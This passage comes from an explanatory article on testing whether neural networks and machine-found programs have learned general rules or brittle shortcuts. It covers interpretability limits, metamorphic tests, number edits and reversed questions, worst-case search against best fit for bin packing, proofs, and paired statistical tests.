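|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 3 of 60 | 5.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 43 of 60 | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 0 of 60 | 7.2% |

General unreliability could explain most of the changes seen with new names. If a model solves each version of a problem independently with probability $p$, it solves the original but fails the altered version with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25%. The figures for number formats are far above that limit, so the format itself must have made a difference. It may have affected the calculation or only the way the models wrote their answers.

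For the patching test, Han and colleagues copied activations, one layer at a time, from the original problem into the altered version. This usually corrected Llama's answer, which suggests that the wording affects the answer through a narrow part of the network. But, as in Naganna and colleagues' repairs, the copied activations may have contained the solution.

Patching hardly ever worked for the other two models, and Han and colleagues conclude that these models' failures are spread across many layers. Yet switching off a single feed-forward component corrected 29 of Qwen's 60 answers. Some of these corrections may be luck, since the researchers tried every layer. The study shows roughly where the two runs diverge, but not whether the models lack a rule or misapply one.

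### Several explanations for the same network

Even a complete search of a tiny network can leave several possible explanations of how it works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in more than one way. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for (1, 0) and (0, 1).

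The researchers found 85 parts of the network that computed XOR perfectly on their own, each with more than 500 consistent interpretations on average. They also tested two candidate algorithms by changing activations. Both passed perfectly, and between them they could be placed in the network in 159 different ways. Changing activations therefore rules out many explanations but does not always leave just one. Larger networks had more valid explanations, while networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer.

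XOR has only four possible inputs, so all these explanations predict the same answers. On a task with more inputs, rival explanations can predict different mistakes, as they did when Sasaki and colleagues asked models to compare lengths. The researchers also changed the models' activations. Changing the activations for two cues, which length had the larger number and which had the larger unit, shifted the answers more effectively than changing the activations for the lengths converted to a common unit.

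The most complete accounts of what a network has learned still come from small networks trained on one task, such as the one that adds modulo 113. A large model can use an exact method alongside heuristics, so finding the exact method doesn't show that it produced a particular answer. Researchers would have to switch off each method in turn and see which answers change.

### What would be decisive

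To show decisively that a network has learned a rule, researchers would first need to describe its method completely enough to calculate its answer to any input in the range. The network should still give the same answers when everything outside that method is removed, and fail when the method itself is removed. Changing an intermediate quantity should change the answer by the predicted amount, even on inputs unlike any in training. The modular-addition network comes close to meeting this standard, and Othello-GPT passes the last of these tests. If the range is infinite, researchers must also prove from the network's weights that the method never fails.

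We would have decisive evidence that a network has learned a narrow solution if we could describe the cue it uses and correctly predict which new inputs will make it fail. Failing to find the rule inside the network is not enough, as the search for black and white discs in Othello-GPT showed.

When a network fails on some inputs, a good account of its internals should also predict what will fix it. If the taxi network fails because it loses track of its location late in long rides, training it on more long rides should remove most of its illegal moves. If it still made them on new long rides, the explanation would be incomplete.

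## How to test a solution for brittleness

Few people can examine a system's activations, but anyone who can run a solution can test it on inputs of their choosing.

### State the range first

Testers should start by writing down which inputs the solution is supposed to handle. Suppose 200 items all have size 66 and each bin holds 150. Best fit puts two items in each bin and uses 100 bins. FunSearch's packing rule with the nine gap scores uses 200, because it picks the bin with the highest score, and an empty bin scores 0.99 while adding a second item to a bin would leave a gap of 18, which scores 0.98. This is a bad failure if the rule is supposed to handle any list of sizes from 20 to 100, but a list of 200 identical sizes will practically never occur if the rule is only meant for long lists drawn at random from that range.

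The statement should also include every condition that a valid answer must meet. *Vulcan* (2025) describes an evolutionary search for programs that manage a cache (a small, fast store of data). Some appeared to beat a standard method by 3% to 5.1%, but all fifty programs under-reported the memory they used and exceeded their memory limit.

### What each test catches

| Test | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
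| Instances held out by structure | Dependence on the sizes or values in training | Failures after small changes within the training range |
| Changes that should leave the answer alone | Dependence on wording, units or layout | Answers that are wrong in the same way every time |
| Changes that should alter the answer in a known way | Recalled answers | Wrong answers that change by the right amount |
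| Reversed questions | Methods that work in one direction only | Failures that occur only in the original direction |
| Search for instances on which a simple baseline wins | Rare failures | Failures that the baseline shares |
| Small shifts in the solution's constants | Numbers that suit only the training instances | Faults in the form of the rule |
| Proof | Any violation of the proved property within the stated range | Inputs outside its assumptions |

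### Instances held out by structure

A random held-out set has the same quirks as the training set, so testers should hold out whole kinds of instance, such as longer lists or larger values. In *RAISE*, Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026) evolved packing rules on five lists with Weibull item sizes, then tested the rules on 60 datasets that combined four bin capacities, three list lengths and five other distributions of item size.

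With bins of capacity 200 and lists of 5,000 items, best fit used an average of 1.9% more bins than the lower bound. Rules from three standard search methods averaged 3.3% to 4.8% above the bound, though all three beat best fit on one of the five distributions. Testing across a grid of capacities and list lengths also helps identify which change makes a rule perform worse. On lists of 1,000 items, one evolved rule's excess rose from 5.5% to 10.2% as bin capacity increased from 100 to 400, while best fit's stayed at about 2.6%.

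### Expected sameness and expected change

Some tests work even when nobody knows the right answer. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) describes *metamorphic testing*, a method from 1998 that checks how the output responds to a known change in the input. For example, changing the sign of a number should leave its square the same. The false polynomial that fits the squares of 0 to 4 outputs 1 at $x=1$ but $1-120=-119$ at $x=-1$, so it fails this test.

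*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) adapted the idea to language systems. Its *invariance tests* change the input in ways that should leave the output the same, and its *directional expectation tests* change the input in ways that should alter the output in a known way. Testers need both, because a system that answers "24" to everything passes every invariance test. Both kinds also work on programs. Changing the units, which breaks FunSearch's packing rule, is an invariance test. Doubling every distance on a map is a directional test, because the length of the planned route should double.

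With language, some apparent failures are false alarms because a paraphrase can slightly change the meaning. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 such tests on three models, which failed 18% of them on average. They checked 937 failures by hand and found that only about 60% were real faults. If that share holds for all the failures, the true failure rate is closer to 11%.

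### Changing one number

One way to test whether a model is recalling an answer is to change a number in the problem. If Ana buys 6 boxes of 4 pencils, she has 24 pencils. If the 6 is changed to a 7, a model that reasons will answer 28, but a model that recalls the original will still answer 24. A model that makes a slip will probably give some other number, so an answer of 24 is stronger evidence of recall than another wrong answer would be.

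In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), Liu, Zhao and colleagues tried this with school problems in 11 languages. They used only problems that a model could solve without writing out any reasoning, since recall might explain those successes. They changed one number in each problem, usually by 1 or 2. As a control, they paraphrased each problem without changing its answer. The table gives the results in English for three versions of DeepSeek-R1.

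| Parameters | Old answer after edit, no reasoning | Old answer after edit, with reasoning | Paraphrase solved, no reasoning | Paraphrase solved, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31% | 25% | 70% | 100% |
| 14 billion | 27% | 16% | 86% | 100% |
| 32 billion | 32% | 20% | 81% | 99% |

The models gave the old answer less often when they wrote out their reasoning, which suggests that they mostly recalculate. Even the lower rates probably overstate recall. About 10% of the edits did not change the correct answer, which could account for half of the largest model's 20% rate. A question also counted as a match if any of ten tries gave the old answer, so a model that gives it in only 2% of tries would match on about 18% of questions.

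A model that answers without written reasoning may also be estimating. A small edit often changes the correct answer only slightly, so a rough estimate can match the old answer by accident. Testers can check for this by making larger edits, or by running the same test on newly written questions that no model could have memorised.

### Reversed questions

A reversed question supplies the old answer and asks for one of the original numbers, for example: "If Ana has 24 pencils in boxes of 4, how many boxes does she have?" Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REVERSEMATH*, had a language model reverse each problem. They kept a new problem only if a second check found a single solution that matched the original number.

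In one study, 20 models attempted each original and reversed problem ten times. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B fell from 28.2% to 19.0%, DeepSeek-R1-32B stayed at about 96.5%, and Gemma3-4B rose from 84.6% to 88.5%. Reversal makes some problems easier and others harder, so failing one reversed problem is weak evidence of brittleness.

Repeating the original answer is stronger evidence of recall, but models did this in only 0.2% to 5.7% of cases, depending on the dataset. In one case a model correctly calculated −1, objected that a number of feet cannot be negative, and then wrote that $100-|-1|$ is 20, the original answer. The correct result is 99, so the model was probably recalling the 20. Its objection is weaker evidence, because a person might also distrust a question with a negative length.

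### Instances on which a simple baseline wins

Random tests rarely include the worst inputs, so testers should also search for them. For a packing rule, they can start with any list in the stated range, change the sizes slightly, and keep each change that raises

$$R(x)=\frac{\text{bins the rule uses on list }x}{\text{bins best fit uses on list }x}$$

Comparing the rule with the best possible packing would be less informative, because even good heuristics do badly on some lists. Nikoleit and colleagues found lists on which best fit needs close to 1.5 times the minimum number of bins on average, even when the items arrive in random order. A simple search that made random changes to 13 item sizes reached a ratio of 1.478 in three-minute runs, and FunSearch reached 1.497. A short, simple search can therefore be good enough for testing, although FunSearch's list had a simpler pattern that people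 could extend to larger cases.

Nearly every rule loses to some other rule on some instance, so testers should report how large the loss is and how far that instance is from the training instances. *RAISE* limits its search to distributions of item sizes that differ from a training distribution by at most $\varepsilon$ on average. A large loss at a small $\varepsilon$ is strong evidence of brittleness.

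### Shifting the constants

If the solution is a program, testers can also change the numbers in its code. In FunSearch's packing rule, only the order of the scores matters, so lowering the score for gaps of 22 or more from 0.99 to 0.985 changes nothing. Lowering it to 0.975 makes the rule rank gaps of 16 to 21, which score 0.98, above a new bin. If a small change to a number alters the program's behaviour, and the only reason for that number is that it worked in training, it may need to change for different instances.

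General rules can also depend on exact numbers. Changing the exponent in $x^2$ to 2.1 raises the output at $x=6$ from 36 to about 43. A rule that tolerates changes to its numbers may still be narrow. When Sim and colleagues retuned FunSearch's Weibull rule, its excess on Weibull lists of 10,000 items rose by only 0.01 points, although the rule does very badly on other lists. Retuning raised the excess of the rule with the gap scores from 2.47% to 5.16% on 1,000-item lists of its own kind, slightly worse than best fit's 4.94%. Retuning can change the numbers a lot, so testers should also try small changes.

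### Proving a guarantee

A short argument about best fit covers every possible list. Best fit opens a new bin only when an item fits in none of the open ones. Suppose two bins end up no more than half full. The first item in the later bin takes up at most half a bin, so it would have fitted in the earlier one, and best fit would not have opened another. At most one bin can therefore be half full or less. If best fit uses $m$ bins and the minimum is $\text{OPT}$, the items would fill more than $(m-1)/2$ bins, so

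$$\text{OPT}>\frac{m-1}{2}\quad\text{and}\quad m\le 2\,\text{OPT}$$

A longer proof, which Nikoleit and colleagues cite, lowers the factor from 2 to 1.7.

The argument does not work for FunSearch's rule, which sometimes opens a new bin for an item that would fit in a bin already open. Even a failed proof can help a tester, because looking for a list on which this happens repeatedly leads to the 200 items of size 66. A successful proof may guarantee much less than users need, since a factor of 1.7 allows 70% more bins than necessary.

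### Counting pairs

To measure how an alteration affects a language model, testers should ask every question in its original and altered forms and count the pairs by outcome. Suppose 200 pairs give these results.

| | Altered form right | Altered form wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 160 | 12 |
| Original wrong | 4 | 24 |

Accuracy falls from 86% to 82%. Only the 16 pairs with different results show whether the alteration helped or hurt. If it made no difference, each of those pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, in either direction, is

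$$p=2\times\frac{\binom{16}{12}+\binom{16}{13}+\binom{16}{14}+\binom{16}{15}+\binom{16}{16}}{2^{16}}=\frac{2\times2517}{65{,}536}\approx0.08$$

This is McNemar's exact test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare two models on the same items. A $p$ of 0.08 is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the four-point drop could be luck. In 1,000 pairs with the same proportions, the split would be 60 to 20 and $p$ would be about 0.00001, which rules out chance for practical purposes.

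Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. With $b$ pairs right only in the original form, $c$ right only in the altered form and $n$ pairs in all, the standard error of the drop is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

This is 2.0 percentage points for the 200 pairs. With 200 unrelated questions in each form, it would be about 3.7.

A $p$ above 0.05 does not show that the alteration is harmless. The results from the 200 pairs are consistent with a drop of anywhere from about 0 to 8 points. When only five pairs differ, $p$ cannot fall below 0.0625, even if all five differ in the same direction. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) had this problem with its small samples.

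To show that a model is robust, testers should decide beforehand the largest drop they would accept, then check that the data rule out anything larger. This takes about 770 pairs if the limit is 2 points, the true drop is zero and 8% of pairs differ. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes such limits in advance and also compares a model with itself, where any difference must be noise. Paraphrases of the same question are not independent, so it resamples whole questions rather than single paraphrases.

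### Repeated tries and human baselines

A model can solve one form of a question and fail the other by luck, as with the new names in Han and colleagues' test. Testers need to ask each form several times to identify brittle questions. If a model solves the original in all ten attempts and the altered form in none of ten, luck is a very poor explanation. Even with a 50% success rate on both forms, which makes such a split most likely, it would happen about once in a million questions.

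Repeated tries also reduce the noise in the overall score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that on a set of 164 programming questions, two models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing or repeats. Pairing and averaging over repeated answers together reduce this to between 2 and 4 points. Repeats cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 164 questions.

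Testing a model by repeating a question in the same words can make it look more dependable than it is. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared repeated answers to the same wording with answers to equivalent wordings. On one set of factual questions, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% of the time when it changed.

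Testers cannot tell from statistics alone whether an alteration made a question harder. They need to give the original to one group of people and the altered version to a different group, since anyone who has solved one version has a head start on the other. If people also score four points lower on the altered version, a four-point drop in the model's score is not evidence of brittleness. The people tested can also point out ambiguous questions.

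### Common errors

- Some alterations raise the difficulty, for example by making the numbers longer.
- Developers sometimes tune a system on the altered questions, which spoils them as a test. They should keep a second altered set and use it once, at the end. Zhao and colleagues also trained models on reversed problems, and models trained that way need a test with a different kind of alteration.
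- Reporting only the worst result exaggerates brittleness, because luck alone can make scores vary widely between sets of questions, as the calculation for GSM-Symbolic showed.
- An average can hide differences too. Faghih and colleagues found two Llama models with nearly the same average on a general knowledge test. One did 10.0 points better when all five wordings had to succeed, and 9.3 points worse when one success was enough.

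### What a passed test rules out

A solution that fails on a fraction $3/n$ of altered inputs has only about a 5% chance of getting $n$ randomly chosen ones all right, because $(1-3/n)^n\approx0.05$. If a solution passes 300 such tests without a failure, its failure rate is therefore probably below 1%, but a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 10,000 failures in a million uses.

This limit applies only to the kind of alteration tested. Passing with new names, for example, sets no limit on failures with new layouts. The limit also applies to the average over many questions, so the failure rate on any single question is much less certain. A model that fails on one in ten wordings of a question will still pass all seven of seven randomly chosen wordings about 48% of the time.

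An unsuccessful search for failures doesn't give such a percentage, because the result depends on how good the search was. Testers should report how many inputs they tried and how far these were from the training instances, so others can tell whether a longer or wider search is worth running.
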